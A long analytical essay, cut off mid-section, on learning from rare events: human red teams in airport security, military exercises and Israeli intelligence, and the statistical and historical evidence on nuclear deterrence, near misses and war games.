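Macroeconomists have hundreds of central bank announcements to study and 50 US states to compare, but few financial crises or lasting changes in how a country controls inflation. They can estimate how an ordinary rise in interest rates affects markets much more reliably than they can predict what would happen if the public stopped trusting the central bank.

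Nuclear deterrence offers even less to compare. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so countries with and without them have all suffered zero nuclear attacks since then. Researchers can count conventional wars or crises instead, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they did not get them by chance. Pakistan built its bomb largely because of its rivalry with India, and that rivalry would probably have led to crises anyway. Countries without nuclear weapons are not a clean comparison group either, because some, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

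## Red teams in airport security, military exercises and Israeli intelligence

An institution that faces too few real attacks to learn from can have its own people attack it. Some red teams attack a working system, for example by trying to carry a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint, and can count how often they succeed. Others dispute a judgment, such as the belief that an enemy does not want war, and can only try to persuade someone, because only a war would prove them right.

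### Fake bombs at airport checkpoints

In June 2015 ABC News reported that red teams from the Department of Homeland Security had posed as passengers and tried to take fake weapons and explosives through American checkpoints. Screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed 67 of the 70 tests. In one, a tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

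The testers worked for the department's inspector general, John Roth, who finished his report that September. The report probably covered the same 70 tests, since CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* had said that officials were still writing them up, but some outlets described it as covering a new round. According to The Washington Times (2015), the tests took place at eight airports, and Roth blamed the failures on technology, procedures and human error. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes him as saying that the testers had no "special knowledge or training", so a terrorist could have done as well without unusual skill.

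Seventy tests are enough to show a serious weakness. If they were a fair sample, chance alone could make the true detection rate anything from about 1 to 12 per cent, which is poor throughout. The testers also knew exactly what they had hidden, so nobody had to guess what the screeners missed. But the failure rate is only one part of the risk:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × share that get past screening × share that then succeed

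Suppose someone tries to bring a bomb aboard once every ten years, and half the bombs that get past screening work. If screeners miss 96 per cent of them, an attack succeeds about every 21 years. If they miss only half, one succeeds every 40 years. With one attempt a century, the intervals would be about 210 and 400 years. The tests show that screening could improve a great deal, but they don't show how many lives this would save.

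Attacks on American flights have been rare despite such poor screening, which suggests that few people were trying. Perhaps the checkpoints deterred others, since a terrorist who doesn't know the failure rate may expect to get caught. That is a good reason to keep the test results secret, and Roth (2015) told Congress that the TSA was justified in classifying them. But secrecy also spares the agency embarrassment, and embarrassment may have prompted it to act.

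Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. In 2015 Roth said he hoped that the days of the TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending, which implies that it had ignored earlier findings. This time Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered a full review of its procedures, according to Common Dreams (2015). The Washington Times attributes the acting head's removal to the disclosure in June, which suggests that the agency tolerated bad results until the public learned of them.

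### Millennium Challenge 2002

The airport testers chose how to hide their bombs. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, thought he would have similar freedom when he commanded the opposing force in Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million military exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it that July and August to test new ideas about warfare, chiefly "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use superior information to win quickly. The exercise combined real and simulated units, and more than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations. The head of the command, General William Kernan, had told reporters, "This is free play", and said the opposing force could win.

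Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. He then struck first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and started again. They ordered him not to shoot down the aircraft bringing in American troops, barred him from using certain weapons and made him reveal where some of his units were, according to an online history, *Millennium Challenge 2002*. He complained to Army Times that the game "simply became a scripted exercise" (quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading*, 2008).

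The organisers had a reasonable defence of the restart. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said they had constrained Van Riper at some points so the experiment could go ahead. They had spent more than two years preparing it, and thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings and other operations that could not happen if the fleet stayed sunk. The organisers could have recorded the loss as a finding and then refloated the ships to test something else.

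The conclusion they drew is much harder to defend. A spokesman for the command said that the game had validated all the main concepts. Yet the command admitted in its own final report that the organisers had restricted the opposing force until "the end state was scripted", which ensured an American victory. A guaranteed victory is no evidence that the concepts work. Van Riper's post-mortem, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), notes that the plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the main concept, a definition that left out abandoning it.

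Van Riper's early success was weak evidence too, since it came from a single run of a simulation that may have misjudged how well the ships could defend themselves. More runs under the same rules would have helped show whether he had been lucky, but not whether the simulation was realistic. Outsiders also had to wait for his side of the story. A researcher requested the post-mortem in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024). By then the exercise was already notorious. Anderson, who had served on the red team, and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers use it as an example of how not to run a war game and that the command's credibility never recovered.

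### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel, partly because Israeli military intelligence believed that the two countries would not attack until they could hope to win. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. Military intelligence created one and called it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

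Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in peace. Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that by the time of the attack the devil's advocate unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

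The head of the unit had nevertheless disputed this belief four times in the preceding weeks, as The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, gave a talk at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering.

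This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. But he gave dates and said who received the notes, so investigators could check his account. A bigger limitation is that the reported warnings gave a motive but no date, place or method. A commander who accepted them would still not have known how many soldiers to move to the border, or for how long.

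Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion and called it "Jericho Wall". In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. A superior replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary". Soldiers watching the border reported that men with maps were examining the fence and digging holes beside it. The published accounts do not show anyone presenting the sergeant's evidence of how Hamas would attack together with the argument from the head of the devil's advocate unit about why it might.

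Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have made any difference, because Israel's leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. They think military intelligence already had enough information to give a warning. In *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), the intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph (2025) argues that the 1973 failure was mainly one of judgment, while the 2023 failure also reflected a serious failure to gather intelligence. Both views have some support, since Israel had plenty of evidence that Hamas was training for an attack but much less about what Hamas's leaders intended. A red team can reinterpret existing reports but can't fill gaps in collection.

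An earlier warning may have made the next one less believable. Some reports say that Hamas planned to attack at Passover in 2023 and cancelled when it noticed changes in the Israeli deployment. The army then treated the episode as a false alarm, although if the reports are right, the warning was correct and prevented an attack.

Even on the night before Hamas attacked at about 6.30 a.m., officers explained away the warning signs. According to Israel Hayom (2026), the head of Southern Command discussed the signs with other commanders for about half an hour, and all agreed that the chance of an attack in the next few hours was almost zero. It quotes a military intelligence inquiry which found that officers attributed Hamas's unusual behaviour to an exercise or to fear of an Israeli operation. The army's chief of staff, woken at 3.30 a.m., did ask for a review of the intelligence that questioned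 whether Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell describe this as the first known request of its kind from a senior leader.

The army has mostly investigated itself. Its February 2025 findings included a lack of critical internal review, according to the Center for Israel Education. A committee under a retired general later judged two-thirds of the army's 25 core investigations incomplete or insufficient, The Jerusalem Post reported. Roni Numa, the general investigating "Jericho Wall", says in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) that the army failed to realise it did not understand Hamas. He was shocked that some officers had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the army dismissed an intelligence colonel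 who had allegedly disregarded detailed warnings.

These inquiries are poorly placed to find out what ministers did with the notes of 21 and 26 September. A state commission could ask the ministers, but Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for one on the third anniversary of the attack. Israel had studied the surprise attack of 1973 for decades, but Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that groupthink and contempt for the enemy returned.

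### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is easy to ignore because disagreeing is his job. Suppose commanders put the chance of an attack in the coming month at 5 per cent. If an ordinary analyst would warn them before 60 per cent of attacks but in only 5 per cent of quiet months, his warning should raise their estimate to about 39 per cent. A warning from someone who warns every month, whatever he believes, should leave it at 5 per cent unless his reasons are new. The head of the Israeli unit seems to have believed what he wrote, but his readers could not tell that from his disagreement.

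Experiments suggest that people respond differently to sincere dissent and to assigned dissent. In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissent led to more original thinking than a devil's advocate did. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for their own side. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that an assigned devil's advocate helped somewhat in getting groups to look at evidence on both sides, but real disagreement helped more.

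These groups were short-lived, and nobody in them risked a career. In an army, sincere dissenters can risk punishment. Hanauer and Connell report that a senior commander threatened a border sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". An official devil's advocate has some protection against this, so an institution that relies only on sincere dissenters may hear from very few of them.

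The CIA's Red Cell is partly a compromise between the two. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the agency's director, William Colby, proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence after the 1973 war, but nothing came of it. George Tenet created the Red Cell the day after the 9/11 attacks. Clement describes a small group, mostly CIA analysts, that began with terrorist threats and later covered most subjects. In an account reposted by Isegoria, Tenet is quoted as telling its founders, "Tell me things others don't". This task was broader than opposing the majority view, so the Red Cell's members could more easily argue for what they believed.

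The Red Cell also had the director's personal backing, but Jervis pointed out that a year later no red team challenged the agencies' mistaken view of Iraq's weapons. An agency can have a red team and still not use it to test its most important judgment.

### What made a red team count

The four red teams worked under very different conditions.

| Red team | Independence | Access | Measurable result | Who had to respond |
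|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport testers | Outside the TSA | Working checkpoints | Weapons missed | The department's secretary, in practice |
| Millennium Challenge opposing force | Organisers could change its rules | Wide at first, then restricted | Ships sunk, until the restart | The organisers, who were testing their own concepts |
| Israeli devil's advocate | Inside military intelligence | Senior commanders and politicians | None before the attack | Apparently nobody |
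| CIA Red Cell | Semi-independent, inside the CIA | The CIA director | None | Apparently nobody |

These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they may make red teams look less useful than they are. Measurable results seem to have helped the red teams most. The TSA could hardly dispute 67 failures in 70 tests, whereas Israeli commanders could listen to the devil's advocate and keep their opinion. But numbers were not enough for the TSA's earlier auditors, or for Van Riper, because the organisers of his exercise controlled both the rules and the conclusions. Access to senior leaders was not enough either, since the Israeli officer made his case directly to the head of military intelligence without success.

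A red team that disputes judgments could make its results easier to measure by giving probabilities and deadlines. Leaders could also be required to answer in writing and say what evidence would change their minds. If the head of Israeli military intelligence had written that a rehearsal of a mass breach of the fence would worry him, the sergeant's report might have been harder to dismiss. Large attacks are too rare to grade such a team on, but it could also forecast smaller events, such as rocket fire or attempts to cross the fence, and build a record that commanders could check.

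## Wars that never happened as evidence for nuclear deterrence

There has been no world war since 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August of that year. Many strategists credit nuclear deterrence, in which states refrain from attacking because they fear nuclear retaliation. They may be right, but it is much easier to observe that an enemy did not attack than to establish why, because a war that deterrence prevented leaves the same evidence as a war that nobody wanted. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a Dutch think tank's study of common errors about deterrence, compares this problem to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did not bark.

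People conclude from the long peace that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war and that nuclear war is unlikely. The first conclusion could be true and the second false, because nuclear weapons might make wars between great powers much rarer while leaving a serious risk of one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

### Other explanations for the long peace

In 1983 Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz wrote that the probability of war between America and Russia was "practically nil", which they credited to military preparations and the fear of nuclear escalation. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), quotes them and argues that the peace would probably have held without the bomb. He gives four reasons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who lived through it wanted another. Both superpowers were content with what they had won.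 Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over direct conquest. Leaders believed that even a small conflict could grow into a ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons.

The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replies that the countries that started the Second World War wanted more territory, whereas the only two powers able to start a third were satisfied. He also thinks American industry would have deterred Stalin from invading Western Europe. During the Second World War, the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier over half a pound a day. If Stalin had conquered Western Europe, he could not have stopped American factories from supplying a long war against him.

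Mueller shows that there were other reasons for peace, but not that they would have been enough. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* replies that nobody can prove this either way. It adds that nuclear weapons left no doubt about their effects, and so made leaders less tempted to gamble on a cunning plan. Mueller's own history supports this point, since he says that the countries that started the two world wars expected to avoid a long war of attrition. Leaders can more easily convince themselves that a conventional war will go to plan than that a nuclear one will. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller complains that nuclear strategy rests on "a grand counterfactual", but his view that peace would have lasted without nuclear weapons rests on one too.

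Some of Mueller's four causes have since weakened. Few people now remember the Second World War, and Russia was dissatisfied enough to invade Ukraine in 2022. NATO countries armed Ukraine but did not send their armies to fight Russia. Their restraint fits nuclear deterrence somewhat better than Mueller's account, though the fear of a large conventional war could also explain it.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

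If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − yearly risk)^81

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 22% |
| 3% | 8% | 53% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 61% |

The last row comes from a statistical rule of thumb. After n years without an event, 3 ÷ n gives a rough 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk. For 81 years without nuclear war, that bound is 3.7 per cent. If the yearly risk were higher, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been less than about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes very high yearly risks implausible, but it is compatible with a better-than-even chance of nuclear war in the next 25 years.

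The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence for telling lower risks apart. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 per cent. Years without a terrorist attack are weak evidence for the same reason.

The calculation becomes less useful still if the risk changes. The chance of a clean record then depends on the total of all the yearly risks:

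chance of a clean record ≈ e^(−sum of yearly risks)

Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 0.5 per cent a year for 80 years, then jumped to 10 per cent in the 81st. The chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would be 60 per cent, higher than with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year. People living through the last year could look back on 80 years without a nuclear war, even though the danger had just risen twentyfold. The real risk has surely varied, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was more dangerous than an ordinary week in the 1990s.

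There may also be a selection effect, because nobody would be left to do this calculation after a war that killed everyone. But a smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of people to record it.

Whether the past is a good guide depends partly on why states have held back from using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) separates several explanations that researchers often combine. Leaders may fear the damage retaliation would do, or hold back only when they believe the enemy would retaliate. They may regard nuclear weapons as immoral in themselves, or object to killing large numbers of civilians. In the Korean War, for example, some of Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could halt the Chinese army, and one historical account says he held back because of how the public at home and abroad would react.

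These explanations all fit the record so far, but they lead to different predictions about precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. If leaders have held back because of the consequences, such as civilian deaths, these weapons could make nuclear use more likely. If leaders regard any nuclear weapon as unthinkable, their restraint may last. Researchers have tried to test the moral explanations with surveys about hypothetical attacks. Some found that moral rules only weakly constrained the American public, but a rerun of one survey with added questions about law and ethics found a significant effect. Even a clear result would only show what the public says about a hypothetical attack, which may differ from what a president would do in a real crisis.

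### Could the long peace be luck?

Great powers fought each other before 1945, so researchers can at least compare the peace since then with earlier periods. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted an average of two general wars per century among the great powers over the past five centuries, or a risk of 2 per cent a year, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*. At that rate, 81 years without one would happen by chance about 19 per cent of the time. That probability falls to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years.

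That threshold is strict, and weaker evidence can still be useful. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the risk stayed at 2 per cent after 1945 or fell to 0.2 per cent. Eighty-one years of peace should make them about 81 per cent confident that it fell. But the peace does not show why the risk fell. Waltz and Mueller both expected peace, so it gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

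In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset used a larger set of conflicts, 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Large wars began about once every six years before 1940 and about once every 13 years afterwards. To see whether chance could explain the change, he kept each war's start date but repeatedly replaced its size with one drawn at random from the whole set. Clauset reports in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a 64-year period with no more large wars than the five that began in 1940–2003. He estimated that the pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish it from chance.

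The 62 per cent figure overstates the case for luck. It is the chance of a quiet period occurring at any time in 181 years, but people had a reason to look at the years after 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. There were 24 large wars in those 181 years, or about 8.5 for every 64 years. If large wars began at random at that rate, a 64-year period chosen in advance would contain five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. That is still too often to rule out luck, so Clauset's main conclusion holds.

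Clauset's study is also only an indirect test of nuclear deterrence, because most of the wars involved countries without nuclear weapons. He notes that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace among European powers. Nuclear weapons could therefore have prevented great-power wars without much effect on the total number of wars worldwide.

Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) challenges the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence, including war, has declined. Braumoeller objects to measuring war by deaths per head of the world's population, which can fall simply because the population is growing. The Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he found no long-term fall in how often wars occur or how deadly they are. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict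 initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Nuclear weapons alone can't easily explain that fall, because the nuclear powers kept them after the Cold War ended.

According to a comment published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Braumoeller attacks a straw man, since Pinker describes an uneven and reversible decline that mostly came after 1945. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts Braumoeller's findings up to the early 2000s but is more hopeful about the years since. He noted that, except arguably for fighting between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, for the first time since before Napoleon. The run ended two months later, when Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

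Even the claim that the superpowers never fought each other depends on definitions. Reiter and his colleagues count the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones when both countries already had nuclear weapons.

### Which crises count as successes

Crises are more common than world wars, so some researchers have counted how often threats worked in them. The main dispute concerns "extended immediate deterrence", in which one country considers attacking another and a third threatens to intervene. Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), studied 54 such cases from 1900 to 1980. Success was more likely when the defender had close economic and political ties to the country it was protecting and had the stronger forces nearby. Success was not consistently related to formal alliances or the overall strategic balance. In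 a later version of their data, they counted 34 of 58 cases as successes.

Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence* (1990) reviewed the same cases and reached a very different conclusion. It counted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence and at most two as successes, according to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002).

Both sides used the same definition but disagreed about how to tell whether a country had intended to attack. Huth and Russett looked for threatening statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence, because a government may move troops without planning to use them. For example, the Soviet Union put pressure on Turkey in 1946. In *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), Huth and Russett inferred a possible attack from British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements. Lebow and Stein cited historians who thought the pressure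 was purely diplomatic, in which case there was no attack to deter.

Whether deterrence counts as a success can also depend on what the threat was meant to prevent. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in an earlier study, counted it as a failure. The Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin, but it did not attack the Western troops there.

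Each approach has a serious weakness. Huth and Russett can apply their rules consistently but may count bluffs as attacks that deterrence prevented. Lebow and Stein ask a better question, but the documents they need often don't exist, and they have to judge intentions knowing how each crisis ended. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* later presented data for 1895–1985 with compromise as a third outcome. This helps with crises like Munich in 1938, which are hard to classify as successes or failures, but researchers still have to decide which threats of attack were real.

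### The threats that nobody challenges

Fearon argues that better historical research would not have settled the dispute, because countries choose which crises to enter. A government that doubts a defender's resolve may make a demand just to see what it can get. If it expects the defender to fight, it will make the same demand only when it cares enough to risk war. Challenges to a credible defender are therefore rarer, but they come from more determined opponents.

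Suppose 100 governments would like to seize territory from a country with a powerful ally. Ninety are opportunists and ten are determined. If they all expect the ally to fight, only the ten determined ones start a crisis. When the ally threatens war, two back down and eight attack, so the threat succeeds in 20 per cent of crises. If they all doubt that the ally will fight, all 100 start a crisis. When the ally surprises them by threatening war, 80 back down and 20 attack, so the threat succeeds in 80 per cent of crises. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that the ally was better at deterrence when governments doubted it, although more than twice as many of them attacked.

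Fearon finds this pattern in two crises involving Germany. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When President Roosevelt unexpectedly concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, though it was doubtful he would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor backed Austria's demands on Serbia, apparently thinking there was about an even chance that Russia would intervene. Russia's preparations for war were more convincing than Roosevelt's fleet, but they did not stop Germany, because it had already accepted the risk. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and each crisis had many other causes, but they show how a weaker threat can work better than a stronger one.

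The most important successes of nuclear deterrence may therefore be missing from the data, because no leader seriously considered attacking. Deterrence could have a low success rate in crises and still be powerful the rest of the time. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can credit deterrence for every war that nobody started.

### Comparing countries with and without the bomb

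Other researchers compare pairs of countries year by year, so they don't have to choose which crises to include. Earlier work of this kind suggested that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Numbers that large can arise when one group in the data has no wars. The best-fitting estimate is then that war is infinitely less likely for that group, and the software reports the large number it had reached when it stopped searching.

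*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight. This is a useful correction but weak evidence that nuclear weapons make no difference. Today's nine nuclear powers form only 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, would be unlikely to fight anyway. A single war can also change the result, such as the one India and Pakistan fought in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons.

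Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between two countries when only one had nuclear weapons. They think this happens because countries expand their interests after getting the bomb. *Does the bomb really embolden* reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how pairs of countries differ and found this result less robust than it had seemed.

Nuclear weapons may also change the kind of conflict that countries engage in. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. Using a new measure of these conflicts, it found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in them. This resembles the rise in kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. But the rivalries that lead countries to build nuclear weapons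 could also have caused the indirect conflicts.

### Near misses as evidence of safety or luck

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

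An optimist can point out that Petrov had no authority to launch missiles and that Soviet radar would have failed to confirm an attack. A pessimist can reply that relations between the superpowers were terrible that month, and that another officer might have reported the attack as real. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had passed on the warning.

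The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this kind of disagreement in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear accidents and false alarms. Some organisation theorists think that backups, training and learning from mistakes can make dangerous technology very safe, while others think that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems that leave little time to correct errors. Sagan found more support for the pessimists than he had expected. Some safety measures had created danger. In November 1979, for example, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack.

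Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear risk, argues that people give good management too much credit for the absence of nuclear war and overlook luck. In his view, some crises ended safely even though leaders had lost control of events, so a safe outcome does not prove that leaders were in control.

A simple formula shows why the number of near misses does not settle the argument:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that one leads to war

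Suppose historians know of ten serious false alarms since 1945. Because none led to war, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that a given false alarm leads to war is about 26 per cent, which implies a yearly risk of up to about 3 per cent. If historians then discover ten more, false alarms turn out to be twice as common, but the upper bound for each falls to 14 per cent. The upper bound on the yearly risk therefore hardly changes, although pessimists can stress that there were more alarms and optimists that more of them ended safely.

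The details of each incident are more informative. The system was probably fairly safe if three independent checks would each have stopped an attack, but not if preventing one depended on a single officer's guess. But researchers know only about the incidents that governments have disclosed or witnesses have described, and these may not be typical.

### Estimating the risk anyway

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered a study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), did not estimate the risk. It concluded that there was little direct evidence for an estimate, and that analysts often have only experts' judgments to rely on. It listed seven kinds of path to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (when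 a third party draws others in), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. These can overlap, as when an accident causes a false warning, so analysts can't simply add up separate estimates for each path.

Breaking the problem into steps still leaves the risk uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a major crisis each year, a 20 per cent chance that a crisis leads to fighting, and a 5 per cent chance that fighting leads to nuclear use. The yearly risk is then 0.1 per cent. But if each guess could be three times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 2.7 per cent, and 81 years without nuclear war would not rule out even the highest figure. Analysts can also use simulated crises to study how people might behave, though simulations have problems too.

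The National Academies think such methods are more useful for narrower questions, such as which nuclear facilities to inspect or whether one policy is riskier than another. That seems right, because an analyst who doesn't know the total risk may still be able to show that a second check on missile warnings would reduce it.

The follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), looked at how the American government analyses these risks in practice. Its committee found many studies of particular threats and weapons but few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Analysts update its assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary every day, and the commander summarises the results each week for the secretary of defense. Officials briefed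 the president on them at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine.

The assessments are qualitative, so nobody can score them the way they score weather forecasts. Other agencies either didn't know about the tool or dismissed it, and the committee recommended sharing it more widely so that others could criticise it. The tool also covers only threats to vital American interests from nuclear-armed adversaries. It leaves out accidental launches and minor conflicts, even though a small war can grow.

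## War games as a substitute for evidence about nuclear war

In a war game, people play the leaders or commanders in an imaginary conflict, and rules or umpires determine what follows from their choices. Governments have used war games since the 1950s to study nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought one. A game lets researchers watch people make decisions that nobody has had to make, but it can't show that people would decide the same way in a real war.

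*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes games for teaching, for exploring a problem and for answering a specific question. A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something, so its organisers can reasonably bend the rules. In Millennium Challenge 2002, for example, they refloated a fleet that had been sunk in the game so that troops could practise. To test whether a new weapon makes nuclear war more likely, researchers have to run a game many times with the weapon and many times without it, assign players at random and keep everything else the same. Most defence games explore a problem in a single run, but designers and players tend to draw general conclusions from them.

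### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history based on RAND's archives, compares them.

In the mathematicians' game, a few players jointly ran 19 countries with simplified economies. A table fixed the damage from hydrogen bombs, and a country might lose 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population in an attack. The players readily used the bombs. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and the player running an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied them both. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, hoped such games could predict the consequences of American strategy.

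RAND's social scientists thought this game was absurdly unrealistic. In their own version, players acted as members of a government and could try anything the referees found plausible. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, the last with three senior American diplomats, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions themselves.

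*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint in the second game to its realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did, but acknowledges that it isn't certain why the mathematicians launched so easily. The games also differed in their players, length, secrecy and rules, and one rule may have mattered a great deal. The social scientists told every team except the American one to do what it thought its government would really do. If the Soviet team believed that Moscow would avoid nuclear war, it had to avoid one too, whatever its members felt. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from the players' existing assumptions about how those governments would behave.

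### Officials who held back

The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the State Department. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of 26 such games, played from 1958 to 1972, to study why officials avoid nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. Players who held back feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better. Experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant than other players.

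These records are valuable because they show officials arguing with colleagues rather than threatening an enemy in public. But the organisers invented the crises and could have made them harder or easier to settle, so the fact that two of the 26 games went nuclear does not mean that a real crisis has an 8 per cent chance of doing so.

It is also hard to tell how much morality mattered. Pauly found that players rarely called nuclear weapons immoral. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* replies that people can act on moral feelings without putting them into words, and notes that about 65 per cent of 77 participants in the MIT games reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. That is weak evidence for moral restraint, because fear of losing can also make players emotional.

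### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon began a secret game called Proud Prophet, with several hundred participants. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had suggested it, directed the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so the other players would not know they were involved.

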